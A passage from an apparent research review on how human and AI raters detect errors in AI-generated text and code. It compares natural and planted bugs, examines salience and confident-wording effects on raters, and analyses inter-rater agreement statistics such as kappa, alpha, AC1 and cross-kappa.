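The critics did not significantly help raters judge solutions to difficult programming-contest problems. For each problem, McAleese and colleagues had ChatGPT write many solutions and picked one that passed the tests and one that failed. Raters had 20 minutes to decide which was correct and could not run the code. Their accuracy fell steeply on harder problems, with or without critiques. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the critics had too little computing power, since each critique was a single attempt while a correct solution had taken many.

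This experiment avoids the selection problem in the caught set. A test suite found the natural errors in the failing solutions, so no person had to notice an error for it to be included. The result shows that people can have great trouble with natural errors in code. But the experiment did not compare them with planted bugs in the same problems, and solutions to harder problems are harder to judge whatever the source of the error.

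### Natural and planted bugs in the same circuit designs

A better comparison would put both kinds of bug in the same material, without relying on a person to find the natural ones. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) did this with circuit designs written in Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. The reviewers were twelve AI models. Each read a specification and one design, and had to say whether the design met the specification.

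For 42 of the specifications, Mahmud had three designs: a correct one, a faulty one that a language model wrote while trying to meet the specification, and a copy of the correct one with a planted bug. Each planted bug was a single small change, such as swapping "and" for "or". A simulation confirmed that the correct design passed its tests and both faulty ones failed. Twelve models judged every faulty design, giving 504 verdicts on each kind of bug.

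| Reviewers | Natural bugs missed | Planted bugs missed |
|---|---|---|
| All twelve models | 28 of 504 (5.6%) | 9 of 504 (1.8%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 9 of 42 (21.4%) | 4 of 42 (9.5%) |
| The other eleven | 19 of 462 (4.1%) | 5 of 462 (1.1%) |

Ten of the twelve models missed more natural bugs than planted ones. One missed the same number of each, and one missed a planted bug but no natural ones. The weakest reviewer, Llama 3.3 70B, accounts for about a third of the missed natural bugs, but the difference remains without it. The models rejected correct designs at nearly the same rate in both halves of the comparison (22% and 21%), so a greater tendency to reject designs in one half does not explain the difference.

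Mahmud reports that a difference this large would arise by chance less than one time in a thousand. That calculation treats the 504 pairs of verdicts as independent, but all twelve models read the same 42 designs. A few very difficult bugs could account for many of the misses, which would make the result less certain than it looks.

In an earlier version of the full set of 120 designs, six designs labeled faulty had sound logic and failed only because of quirks in the simulation. These six accounted for half of all the bugs that the models appeared to miss. Mahmud removed them before making the comparison. Otherwise, some of the models' correct verdicts would have counted as missed natural bugs.

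Mahmud suggests that a planted bug is easier to see because it changes one visible symbol, whereas a model's own bug sits in code that the model wrote to look right. This is plausible but untested. The natural and planted bugs differed in more than their source, because each planted bug was a small change to a correct design, while each natural bug was part of a whole design that a model had got wrong.

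The miss rate also varied with the type of planted bug. Across all 50 designs with a planted bug, the models missed 6 of 120 cases (5%) when the bug swapped the two outcomes of an if-then-else expression, which is close to the rate for natural bugs. They missed none of 132 when it swapped "and" and "or". The numbers are small, but they suggest that the type of planted bug can affect the miss rate about as much as whether the bug is planted or natural.

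### Planted errors can be easy or hard

Software engineers have debated for at least two decades whether small artificial changes to code can stand in for real faults. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026), which tests how well models repair code, gives a practical reason to doubt that they can. In a pilot, leading models repaired at least 90% of the programs containing such simple changes, so the researchers asked other models to write bugs that a programmer working on the task might make.

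How hard these bugs were to repair depended on which model had written them. On average, the models under test repaired 83% of the bugs by GPT-5.1-Codex, 76% of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro and 68% of those by Claude Sonnet 4.5. All the bugs were planted, and most other test conditions were the same. The models knew the code was faulty, so the test measured repair rather than detection, but the results show how much the difficulty of planted errors can vary.

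Planting errors can also leave traces in the text. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) tested whether AI reviewers would find contradictions that a model had inserted into scientific papers. Because unnatural wording might give the contradictions away, the researchers asked people to rate how naturally 50 of them read. The ratings were lower for how well the text flowed from sentence to sentence. In OpenAI's study, McAleese and colleagues checked for giveaways by training models to tell altered code from unaltered code. This was difficult for small models, so the planted bugs had no trivial marker.

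Planted errors can look natural individually but be unrepresentative as a set. *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026) compared students' programs with programs in which a model imitated students' mistakes. People took 164 of the 196 imitations for student work. They rated the imitations as more plausible than the real programs, because each imitation tended to contain one clean, recognisable mistake. More than two-thirds of the imitated mistakes were faulty conditions or errors at the boundary of a range. The students' mistakes were more varied, and 28% fell into a catch-all category. The natural errors in this study came from people, not a model, and the raters judged whether the mistakes were plausible without having to find them. But a planted set with the same bias would leave out many of the messier errors that raters meet in practice.

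### A comparison with human raters

An older experiment comes closer to a matched test with people. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, asked raters to criticise summaries that answered questions about a text. Each question had three summaries. A model wrote one, and a person wrote the other two, one honestly and one with a deliberate flaw meant to be hard to detect. Six raters who had not seen the text before each reviewed one summary, half of them with help from a model's critiques.

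This design keeps the question and the source text constant, unlike OpenAI's later study of code, but it still does not isolate the effect of planting an error. The deliberate flaw was in a summary written by a person, while the natural model errors were in one written by a model, so the writing differed too. Raters also had to list as many faults as they could, but only the deliberate flaw was known in advance, so the number they listed does not measure recall, the share of all faults that they caught.

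A cleaner test would take an answer containing a model's own error that a program can confirm, then create a second version with that error corrected and one of similar size and type planted elsewhere. Each rater would review only one version. None of the studies above did this with people, so they can't settle whether human raters find a model's own errors harder to catch than planted ones of the same kind.

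### Subtle and conspicuous errors

There is better evidence that an error's size and visibility matter. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers on astrophysics and machine learning, making each error subtle, clear or blatant. A subtle numerical error might be a mismatch in the second decimal place between the abstract and the main text, while a blatant one might be a set of percentages that add up to more than 100.

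Twelve AI reviewers read the papers, and almost all of them caught blatant errors at a higher average rate than subtle ones. The three strongest systems found between 57% and 73% of the subtle errors, and the weakest missed most errors at every level of subtlety. All the errors were planted, so the higher detection rate for blatant errors can't be explained by whether an error was planted or the model's own.

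The three levels only roughly match the distinction between subtle and conspicuous errors. They partly reflect how serious an error is, and the lowest level includes typos, which a reader can see without checking anything. The citation results fit the distinction better, because a reviewer often has to open the cited paper to notice that its findings are misreported. In astrophysics, a system that always retrieved the cited papers found 47% of the citation errors, and no other system found more than 27%. In machine learning, where the models' knowledge of the literature seemed better, retrieval gave no clear advantage.

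Zubeldia and colleagues tested only AI reviewers, and caution that their planted errors may not match the mix in real papers. The evidence on human raters is less direct but supports the same conclusion. People have caught nearly all the natural errors in short answers that were easy to check, but only about a fifth of the errors in long medical answers, where most errors were probably natural. Physicians caught planted errors at a rate between these two. Since natural errors had both the highest and lowest catch rates, the source of an error does not seem to be what matters most. However, the studies differed in many other ways, including their instructions and the length of the text.

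The evidence therefore supports a distinction between subtle and conspicuous errors better than one between natural and planted errors. The source of an error still matters when planted errors are used to test raters. A test made of swapped symbols may overstate how many natural errors the raters would catch, while a test made of bugs that a critic had missed may understate it.

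## What do raters notice, and what do they pass over?

Raters may miss subtle errors partly because of salience bias, the tendency to judge by the features that stand out, whatever their importance. They are more likely to notice a sentence that breaks off halfway than a wrong passenger count, though the wrong count may matter more.

If raters have this bias, they should read some parts of an answer less closely than others, and visible faults should affect their scores more than equally serious hidden ones. They should also catch fewer errors when someone rewords an answer without changing its facts. This last result would be the best evidence, because the other two can have causes other than bias. A rater may sensibly stop reading an answer that is clearly worse than its rival, and a refusal may lower a score because it is a serious fault, not just a visible one.

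### Where raters look

de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, recorded how raters read pairs of chatbot answers. The screen blurred the text except around the mouse pointer, so raters had to move the mouse along the lines to read. The researchers took 1,000 pairs from an older set of preference data and had three people judge each pair. The result, a dataset called PreferRead, contains each rater's choice and the time the pointer spent on each word.

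Raters skipped few words at the beginning of an answer and increasingly more towards the end. They skipped about 22 words on average in the answer they rejected, compared with 16 in the one they chose. De Langis and colleagues infer that people often make up their minds partway through. Raters most often went back to reread the answer they were about to choose.

Raters can notice a fault in an answer and still prefer that answer. In one case, a user asked for interesting flavourings for beef patties, and one answer drifted into a remark that mayonnaise is used as a weapon. The rater's record shows that they lingered on that phrase but chose the answer anyway.

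PreferRead can't show how many errors raters missed, because nobody checked the answers for errors. Pairs of raters who agreed had read 58% of the words, and pairs who disagreed had read 57%, a difference well within chance. (Even careful readers wouldn't come close to 100%, because they pass quickly over words such as "a" and "the".) de Langis and colleagues take the similarity as a sign that skimming does not necessarily harm the ratings. But agreement is a poor test of that, because two raters who both skip the last paragraph will both miss an error in it, and their labels will match.

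An eye-tracking study, *OASST-ETC Dataset* (Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025), found what looks like the opposite. In a laboratory, 24 people read pairs of answers from an older data set, written by volunteers playing the part of a chatbot. Readers spent slightly more time per word on the rejected answers than on the preferred ones, and their eyes stopped on each word slightly more often.

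The two results are compatible. In the eye-tracking study, a "rejected" answer was one that raters of the original data set had ranked lower, regardless of what the 24 readers thought of it. Readers also saw one answer at a time and had to score it before moving on, which gave them a reason to finish it. In PreferRead, raters saw both answers together and could stop reading one as soon as the other looked better. The rejected answers in the laboratory were also shorter and may have been harder to follow.

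Neither study used answers from recent chatbots. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) used newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3, and tracked the gaze of 59 crowdworkers through their webcams. On average, people again paid more attention to the early part of an answer, especially a long one. But individuals varied widely. Some read steadily to the end, some turned back partway, and some barely read the answer at all. People also went through the left-hand answer faster than the right-hand one.

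Raters are therefore less likely to read an error near the end of a long answer. None of these studies measured how much this lowers the chance of catching it. Raters may also read a sentence without checking it. For example, the miscounted ship passengers were in the first sentence of a very short summary.

### Which faults move a score

The best-known study of how raters weigh faults is *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023). It collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Four language models of the time wrote most of them, and the rest came from the original data sets. One group of crowdworkers gave each text an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. A different group checked each text for ten types of error, such as refusing a reasonable request, repetition or a false statement. A regression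 then estimated how far each type of error lowered the overall score.

Refusals lowered raters' scores most. Factual errors and misstatements of information from the request had much smaller effects. The types of error with no measurable effect were also the rarest, each occurring in fewer than 1% of the texts.

Salience bias would produce this pattern, but a fair-minded rater might give similar scores, since a refusal leaves the user with nothing, while a guide with one wrong detail may still be mostly useful. The regression also relied on crowdworkers to mark which texts had factual errors. If many of their marks were false alarms, the estimated effect of a real factual error would be too small. However, the marked errors were ones that somebody had noticed, and unnoticed errors probably lowered the scores even less.

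Bias shows more clearly in an attention check from the same study, in which Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed raters a text that a model had written for a different request. Raters scored it below the other text in the pair more than 97% of the time, so nearly all of them were paying attention. But they also marked these texts as factually wrong more often, although they were instructed to judge the facts regardless of the request. The researchers suspect that a rater's first impression influences their other judgments. An obvious fault can then lead a rater to report factual errors that are not there, and a good impression may lead them to overlook real ones.

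Later work on preferences suggests the same thing, though it also has gaps. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) estimates how an average user chooses between two answers that differ only in their judged accuracy, scored out of 10.

| Comparison | How often the first answer wins |
|---|---|
| Accuracy 10 against accuracy 7 | 57% |
| Accuracy 7 against accuracy 3 | 73% |
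| Longer answer (by one standard deviation) against shorter | 60% |

Users almost never pick an answer that scores 0 for accuracy, but accuracy has little effect on their choice when an answer is mostly right, which is where subtle errors are likely to be. Some users may have seen the errors and cared more about something else. An estimated 16% of users gave no weight to judged accuracy.

Participants in PRISM, the data set with the question about the South African president, rated the importance of factual answers at 88.7 out of 100 on average, nearly tied with helpfulness at the top of the list. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) compared participants' stated priorities with the scores they gave 29,347 answers. Length, formatting and refusal language, which the survey had not asked about, were at least as closely tied to the scores as text measures meant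 to capture the qualities it had asked about. But Chen and colleagues did not check whether the answers were accurate, and many of the conversations were about values or controversial topics, so their results can't show whether participants overlooked false statements.

*LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) examined how factual accuracy and other qualities predicted which of two long answers people preferred. In a sample of about 5,000 pairs, coherence and completeness were the best predictors, while factual accuracy, as scored by a program, had a moderate influence, similar to that of conciseness. This is weak evidence about paid raters, because about 70% of the pairs came from Reddit and Stack Exchange, where preferences were inferred from the votes of readers who had not agreed to check anything.

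Raters' reactions to formatting are hard to interpret for the same reason as their reactions to refusals. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analyses votes on a French website where users compare chatbots. More bold text was associated with better odds of winning, most strongly among the lowest-rated models. But models that organise their answers well may also use more headings and bold text, so we can't tell from the votes alone whether users preferred the formatting or the better answers.

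### Confident wording

In a second experiment with 1,500 texts, Hosking and colleagues varied the style to separate its effects from those of substance. They gave the models hidden instructions to write cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or assertively, as if very knowledgeable. Other instructions were to use simple or complex language. Crowdworkers again marked the errors, and the three researchers carefully marked a subset of 300 texts themselves. They called their own labels "expert" but acknowledged that these were not strictly unbiased.

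| Style of the text | Factual errors found by crowdworkers | Factual errors found by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.3% of texts | 20.3% of texts |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

These figures leave out texts in which the model refused to answer. The crowdworkers reported errors at about a fifth of the researchers' rate in ordinary texts, more than half in cautious ones and less than a tenth in assertive ones. These fractions don't measure the share of real errors the crowdworkers caught, because some of their marks may have been wrong and the two groups did not mark the same number of texts. Still, the crowdworkers reported the most errors in the cautious texts, where the researchers found the fewest.

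The researchers' percentages are based on small samples. The 300 texts were divided among five styles, so each style had about 60 before refusals were removed. The percentages correspond to roughly 12 faulty texts in the ordinary style, 6 in the cautious style and 14 in the assertive one, so a few different decisions would change them noticeably.

The instructions also changed the content of the texts, not only their tone. For a question about how to make sloe gin, one model's cautious answer included a disclaimer about its limited knowledge and described how to make ordinary gin instead, while its assertive answer gave a recipe. Cautious texts tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. The crowdworkers may have missed more errors in the assertive texts partly because those texts had more facts to check or contained different kinds of errors.

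Complex language had no such effect. Crowdworkers reported factual errors at about the same rate in simple and complex texts (5.1% and 4.4%), although the researchers found somewhat fewer in the complex ones. Raters gave higher overall scores to texts they found more assertive, and a reward model can learn this preference.

A newer experiment varied the tone of explanations while keeping their content fixed. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed 800 people a picture, a short description of a situation and an AI model's explanation of why somebody's conduct was acceptable or not. Some explanations had no errors. In the others, the researchers had removed a necessary step, planted a contradiction or added an invented detail. They then adjusted the tone by swapping words, such as "might" for "definitely". Each person read one explanation and said whether it contained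 a factual or logical error.

People reported an error in 50.4% of the hedged explanations, 47.0% of the neutral ones and 40.5% of the confident ones. The difference between neutral and confident wording was statistically significant, though not by a wide margin. Only a few words had changed, so a difference in the facts can't explain the gap.

The percentages for the three tones appear to include the sound explanations, which people flagged 15.5% of the time. Those percentages average only 46%, while people flagged 69% of the explanations with a contradiction, 66% of those with an invented detail and 39% of those with a missing step, an average of about 58%. Confident wording may therefore have made people less willing to report any error, real or imagined, as well as less able to notice one. Park and colleagues report that tone had the largest effect on missing steps, which suggests that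 people did miss more real errors.

The missing steps were the hardest errors to find, perhaps because nothing in the text showed that a step was missing. Some readers may also have thought the step too obvious to state. In Biro's experiment, however, physicians reading draft messages caught omissions about as often as false statements.

People who missed a planted error agreed with the model's verdict more than those who caught it (4.08 versus 3.30 on a seven-point scale). Agreeing with a conclusion may discourage readers from checking the reasoning, or finding an error may make the conclusion less convincing, but we can't tell which from this experiment. The experiment also dealt with moral judgments, and its participants read one item each, whereas a paid rater may read hundreds.

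### Rare errors and early finds

Research on visual search suggests another reason why a reader might miss an error. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to look for tools among other objects in pictures that resembled luggage X-rays. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. People who seldom find anything become quicker to decide that nothing is there. Psychologists call the increase in misses the low-prevalence effect.

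Some of those misses were errors in responding. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, let people take back their last answer, and most of the effect disappeared. But Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) found that people still missed many rare targets in harder, more luggage-like pictures, even when they could correct themselves.

Rating AI text shares some of these features. Cecil and Freedman's raters had reason to expect mostly accurate text, and they missed far more errors than the experts in the study by Kamoi and colleagues, where most answers contained an error, as the low-prevalence effect predicts. But the medical answers were also longer and harder to check, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of rarity.

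The analogy is also limited because a tool is recognizable when someone looks at it, whereas a false sentence can look exactly like a true one. When subtle errors are rare, raters probably miss more of them because they are less inclined to look anything up in the first place. If so, a test in which half of the answers contain planted errors will overstate how well the same raters do in ordinary work, however natural the errors are.

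The other finding comes from radiology. Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (1990), in *Satisfaction of search in diagnostic radiology*, added artificial nodules to chest X-rays, some of which already showed a different abnormality. Radiologists were worse at detecting the original abnormality when a nodule had been added. The name "satisfaction of search" comes from the idea that they stopped looking once they had found something. Later eye-tracking work showed that radiologists often kept searching and looked at the abnormality they failed to report, so stopping early is only part of the explanation.

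A rater who spots the broken ending of the ship summary may likewise never check the number of passengers. The label will still be right if the rater only has to mark the summary as faulty, but if the rater has to mark every faulty sentence, the miscount stays in the data as correct text. A rater comparing two answers may also reject this summary for an answer that has no obvious fault but contains a worse hidden error.

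Raters in PreferRead skipped more in rejected answers, which would fit this account, but de Langis and colleagues did not record whether a rater had found a fault before skipping the rest. The X-ray experiments changed one thing at a time. Researchers could do the same with text by taking an answer with a hidden fault, adding an obvious fault to half the copies, and counting how many raters still found the hidden one.

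### Instructions, time, pay and knowledge

A simpler explanation than salience bias is that raters may give factual errors little weight because nobody asked them to do otherwise. Hosking and colleagues found some evidence that looking for errors first makes raters give them more weight. Crowdworkers who marked specific errors also gave each text an overall score, and those scores were more closely related to almost every type of error than the scores of people asked only for an overall judgment.

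Better instructions did not make the errors easy to find, though. The error-marking group's instructions defined each type of error and suggested checking facts on Wikipedia or Google. In the second experiment, the group still reported factual errors in only 4.3% of ordinary texts, while the researchers reported them in 20.3%.

Raters can also mix up criteria that are clearly defined. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), three evaluators judged chatbot answers over three rounds. They often confused correctness with relevance or consistency, and relied more on fluency and structure as the tasks became denser. All three belonged to the research team, and both the tasks and the evaluation forms changed between rounds, so the findings are suggestive at most.

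Lack of time is a more serious alternative explanation. Hosking and colleagues paid raters 60 pence to check a pair of texts, which came to a median of more than £13 an hour. A typical rater must therefore have spent less than three minutes on two texts and a list of error types for each, which left little time to look up facts. A fixed payment per pair also rewards speed. PreferRead's raters, who received $3 for a tutorial and ten comparisons, had the same incentive.

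Haste could explain much of the gap between the crowdworkers and the researchers, but it doesn't readily explain why the gap was wider for assertive texts, since the pay was the same for every style. In the experiment by Park and colleagues, detection rates barely changed when the researchers left out the fastest responses. OpenAI's raters spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code and still overlooked planted bugs. None of these studies varied the pay or the time allowed, so they can't show how many more errors a slower or better-paid rater would catch.

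Raters miss some errors because they don't know the relevant facts and so have no reason to question a false claim that sounds right. But the physician who missed the error in the sentence about colitis and greasy stools did know the relevant fact.

Erickson and Mattson (1981), in *From words to meaning*, asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Most answered "two", although they knew that the ark was Noah's. Moses fits the setting well enough for people to miss the mistake. A name from outside the Bible would have been much easier to catch. Language models often make similar errors, since they tend to put a plausible word where the right one should be.

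What raters know can also affect how much they rely on what stands out. A rater who can't judge a claim, or has no time to look it up, may go by the answer's tone instead. In the texts that Hosking and colleagues checked, confident answers were wrong at least as often as ordinary ones, so a confident tone was no reason to trust an answer more.

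## What does agreement between raters show?

Researchers who collect human labels usually give some items to two or more raters and report how well they agreed. Agreement can be high even when every rater missed the same errors, and the reported figure depends heavily on which statistic the researchers choose. In Cecil and Freedman's study, pairs of raters agreed 85% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was only about 0.15.

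### Four measures of agreement

Suppose two raters read the same 1,000 sections of chatbot text, 100 of which contain an error. Each rater catches 20 of the errors and raises no false alarms, so each has a recall of 20%. In Case A, their catches are independent, meaning one rater is no more likely to catch an error because the other did. On average, both raters will catch 4 of the errors (20% of 20), only one will catch another 32, and neither will catch the remaining 64.

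Percent agreement is the share of items that get the same label from both raters. These two disagree about 32 sections, so they agree on 96.8%. That is only slightly higher than the roughly 96.1% expected if each had flagged 20 sections at random.

The other three statistics correct for this kind of luck. Each can be written as

(observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The statistics differ in how they define chance agreement.

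Cohen's kappa, from 1960, defines chance agreement as the agreement expected between two raters who label every item independently but keep their own rates of flagging. If they flag shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the items, chance agreement is *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂). In Case A, both shares are 0.02, so chance agreement is 0.9608. Observed agreement is 0.968, so kappa is (0.968 − 0.9608) ÷ (1 − 0.9608), or about 0.18.

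Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected between two labels drawn at random from all the raters' labels. *Multi-Label Agreement* (Menzner and Leidner, 2026) gives the expected disagreement as 2*p*(1 − *p*) × *M*/(*M* − 1), where *p* is the share of all labels that are flags and *M* is the number of labels. With 2,000 labels, the last factor hardly matters, and alpha is also about 0.18. Alpha pools the raters' flagging rates, whereas kappa keeps them separate, so the two statistics diverge when one rater flags much more than the other. Alpha can also handle more than two raters and missing labels.

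Gwet's AC1 assumes that raters guess only on hard items, by flipping a fair coin. Nobody can observe which items are hard, so AC1 estimates their share from how evenly the labels are split. The estimate is 4*p*(1 − *p*), which is 1 when half the labels are flags and close to 0 when almost none are. A coin-flip guess matches the other rater's label half the time, so chance agreement is half that share, or 2*p*(1 − *p*). In Case A, chance agreement is 0.039 and AC1 is about 0.97.

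### Same recall, different agreement

Now suppose 20 of the errors are obvious and the other 80 are subtle. In Case B, both raters catch the 20 obvious errors and miss all the subtle ones.

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors that both raters flag | 4 | 20 |
| Errors that only one rater flags | 32 | 0 |
| Errors that neither rater flags | 64 | 80 |
| Sound sections that both raters pass | 900 | 900 |
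| Percent agreement | 96.8% | 100% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.18 | 1 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.18 | 1 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.97 | 1 |
| Recall of each rater | 20% | 20% |

Each rater is exactly as good in Case B as in Case A, but the pair is worse because together they find 20 errors instead of 36. Every agreement statistic is still higher in Case B, where both raters miss the other 80 errors, because agreement measures whether raters notice the same things, not whether they are right.

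Statisticians call these two properties reliability and validity. Reliable labels are consistent between raters, and valid labels measure what they are supposed to measure. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a survey of agreement statistics, warns that raters can agree well just because their guidelines are oversimplified or biased. An instruction to flag only "obvious mistakes" would probably push raters from Case A towards Case B.

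Better work by one rater can even lower agreement. If one of the raters in Case B starts checking every claim and finds all 100 errors, percent agreement falls from 100% to 92% and kappa falls from 1 to 0.31. A manager who judged raters by how often they matched their colleagues could penalize this rater for being more accurate.

Hosking and colleagues' study of confident wording comes close to a real example. For their first set of texts, they reported AC1 scores from 0.64 for factual errors to 0.94 for refusals, which they described as good agreement. But in their second set, crowdworkers following a similar procedure reported factual errors in ordinary texts only about a fifth as often as the researchers did. The AC1 scores did not indicate a gap that large. They do suggest that raters agree more about an obvious fault than about one they have to look up, which is how Hosking and colleagues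 interpret them.

### Why kappa and alpha fall when errors are rare

Raters who seldom flag anything will agree on most sections by chance, so the same rate of agreement gives them a lower kappa. If two raters agree on 90% of sections, their kappa is 0.80 when each flags half the sections, 0.44 when each flags 10%, and slightly below zero when each flags 5%. Alpha behaves in almost the same way. Statisticians call this the prevalence problem, or the kappa paradox.

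It can make the same raters look good on one set of texts and poor on another. Suppose that two raters each catch 80% of errors and wrongly flag 5% of sound sections, independently of each other. Only the share of sections with an error changes in this table:

| Sections with an error | Percent agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 79% | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| 10% | 88% | 0.46 | 0.85 |
| 1% | 90% | 0.10 | 0.89 |

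In the last row, 1,000 sections contain 10 errors. Each rater catches 8 of them but also raises about 50 false alarms, mostly on different sections from the other rater's. Only about 15% of one rater's flags match a flag from the other, compared with 76% in the first row. Kappa falls because the raters mostly flag different sections, while percent agreement rises because both pass so many sound ones.

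Kappa can also be low because raters miss most of the errors, as in Case A. Those raters raise no false alarms, and their kappa would be even lower (0.11) if half the sections contained an error, so the rarity of errors does not explain their low kappa.

Very common errors lower alpha just as very rare ones do. Most of the sections that Cecil and Freedman sent to adjudicators contained errors. Physicians agreed with each other more often than fact-checkers did, but their alpha was lower, at 0.05 against about 0.15. In the physicians' 114 paired judgments, both said "no error" only twice, so there was little evidence that they could agree on which sections were sound. With so few pairs, the physicians' alpha is very uncertain (its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.12 to 0.27), so the difference in alpha doesn't show that the fact-checkers were more consistent.

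### Is that a flaw?

Kilem Gwet, who devised the AC1 coefficient, thinks kappa subtracts too much for chance agreement. In *Constructing Agreement Coefficients*, a book chapter published by AgreeStat, he argues that kappa's calculation of chance agreement makes sense only if the raters' labels are independent on every item. But real raters look at the same material and find much of it easy. A doctor diagnoses textbook cases with little error and guesses, if at all, on difficult ones. In Gwet's example, two clinicians classified patients with back pain into three types and agreed on 65% of them. Kappa was 0.32 and AC1 was 0.53.

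Others think the fall in kappa is appropriate. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023) quotes Kraemer and colleagues' reply to this kind of criticism, which is that high reliability is very hard to achieve by any measure when the people or items being rated are nearly all alike. On this view, kappa measures how well the raters can distinguish between the items they are rating. When 99% of the items are sound, even a low rate of false alarms will obscure the real differences.

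Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, also object to AC1. They point out that its term for chance agreement, 2*p*(1 − *p*), is the probability that two independent raters with the same flagging rate *p* will *disagree*. For a fixed level of agreement, AC1 therefore goes up as the labels become more lopsided, while kappa goes down. In one of their examples, restated here for errors, two raters each flag 10% of the sections and never flag the same one. The raters agree on 80% of sections, the lowest agreement possible at those flagging rates. Kappa is −0.11, but AC1 is 0.76.

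The objection is especially strong when errors are rare. If two people each flagged 20 of the 1,000 sections at random, their AC1 would be about 0.96, almost the same as the 0.97 in Case A, so the statistic hardly distinguishes raters who read the text from people who did not.

The assumption behind AC1, that lopsided labels mean raters were seldom in doubt, also fits overlooked errors badly. A rater who overlooks an error adds another "no error" label without feeling any doubt, so missing more errors makes the labels more lopsided and lowers the allowance for chance agreement.

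Some experimental evidence supports Gwet. In *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities*, Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2022) had more than 300 people judge the lengths of bars on a screen. The researchers knew the right answers and recombined the judgments into 384 rating sessions, varying the difficulty, the number of categories and how lopsided the answers were. When the answers split 99 to 1, kappa and alpha averaged about 0.04, while what the researchers call true reliability was 0.56. Across all sessions, percent agreement predicted true reliability best, and AC1 came closest to its value.

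The result depends on how Zhao and colleagues defined true reliability. They subtracted twice the share of pairs in which both raters were wrong from observed agreement, reasoning that two people guessing between two similar bars will agree on the wrong one about as often as the right one. With two categories, this formula depends only on the raters' average accuracy. It gives 0.84 in both Case A and Case B because the raters correctly pass 900 sound sections, even though each rater misses 80% of the errors. The experiment is good evidence that kappa can badly understate accuracy on lopsided data. It provides little evidence about recall, and guessing between two bars is different from overlooking the same false sentence.

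In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms discussed on social media, two raters checked samples of the system's output and judged most of it correct. Kappa fell to 0.000 on some samples because one rater had given every item the same label. The study attributes the low values to the prevalence problem and cites high AC1 and percent agreement as evidence of strong reliability. But a kappa of zero is reasonable there, because a rater who gives every item the same label has not shown any ability to tell good items from bad ones. If one rater in the 1,000-section example flagged nothing and the other found all 100 errors, they would still agree on 90% of the sections and have an AC1 of 0.89.

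Whether to count agreement that an item has no errors depends on how raters reached it. Menzner and Leidner give the example of aircraft engineers who go through a checklist of possible defects and leave almost every box unticked. Their agreement that a defect is absent is valuable if they inspected each part. But a rater who passes a paragraph of chatbot text may have checked every claim or only skimmed it, and the label is the same either way. Kappa and alpha are therefore more informative than AC1 for rare, subtle errors, provided that readers also know how often the raters flagged anything.

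### Comparing two groups of raters

None of these statistics can reveal an error that everyone in the group misses, but a second group may help. *Cross-replication Reliability* (Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo, 2021) extends kappa to compare two groups that have labeled the same items. It pairs each label from one group with each label from the other, and never pairs labels within a group. Cross-kappa is 1 minus the ratio of the average disagreement between labels of the same item to the average disagreement when items are matched at random.

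A test of cross-kappa, which measures agreement between two groups of raters, used four million judgments of facial expressions in videos, made by people in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur. For sadness, kappa was 0.51 within Mexico City and 0.52 within Budapest, and cross-kappa between them was 0.47, so raters agreed across the two cities almost as much as within them. For contentment, kappa was 0.45 within Mexico City and 0.64 within Kuala Lumpur, but cross-kappa was −0.03, so each group was fairly consistent but had no detectable agreement with the other.

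A low cross-kappa can also result from disagreement within the groups. To allow for this, Wong and colleagues divide the cross-kappa by the square root of the product of the two groups' own kappas. Mexico City and Budapest had a cross-kappa of 0.08 for awe, but each city's own kappa was 0.12. The normalised value was 0.69, so the groups differed much less than the raw figure suggests.

This method would reveal the problem in Case B. If two experts each found all 100 errors, kappa would be 1 within each group, but cross-kappa between the raters and the experts would be 0.31. The method would not reveal the problem if the experts missed the same errors as the raters. Wong and colleagues also do not establish how their statistic behaves when one label is very rare.

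Cecil and Freedman used cross-kappa on the sections that went to adjudicators:

| Groups compared | Cross-kappa |
|---|---|
| Raters and physicians | 0.01 |
| Raters and fact-checkers | 0.01 |
| Physicians and fact-checkers | 0.18 |
| AI judge and physicians | 0.23 |
| AI judge and fact-checkers | 0.40 |

In 70% of comparisons between a rater and a physician, the physician saw an error where the rater had not. The reverse happened in fewer than 3%. However, most of these sections were in the pool because earlier judgments conflicted, so raters and physicians would probably agree more on a random sample.

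### Cut-offs for "good" agreement

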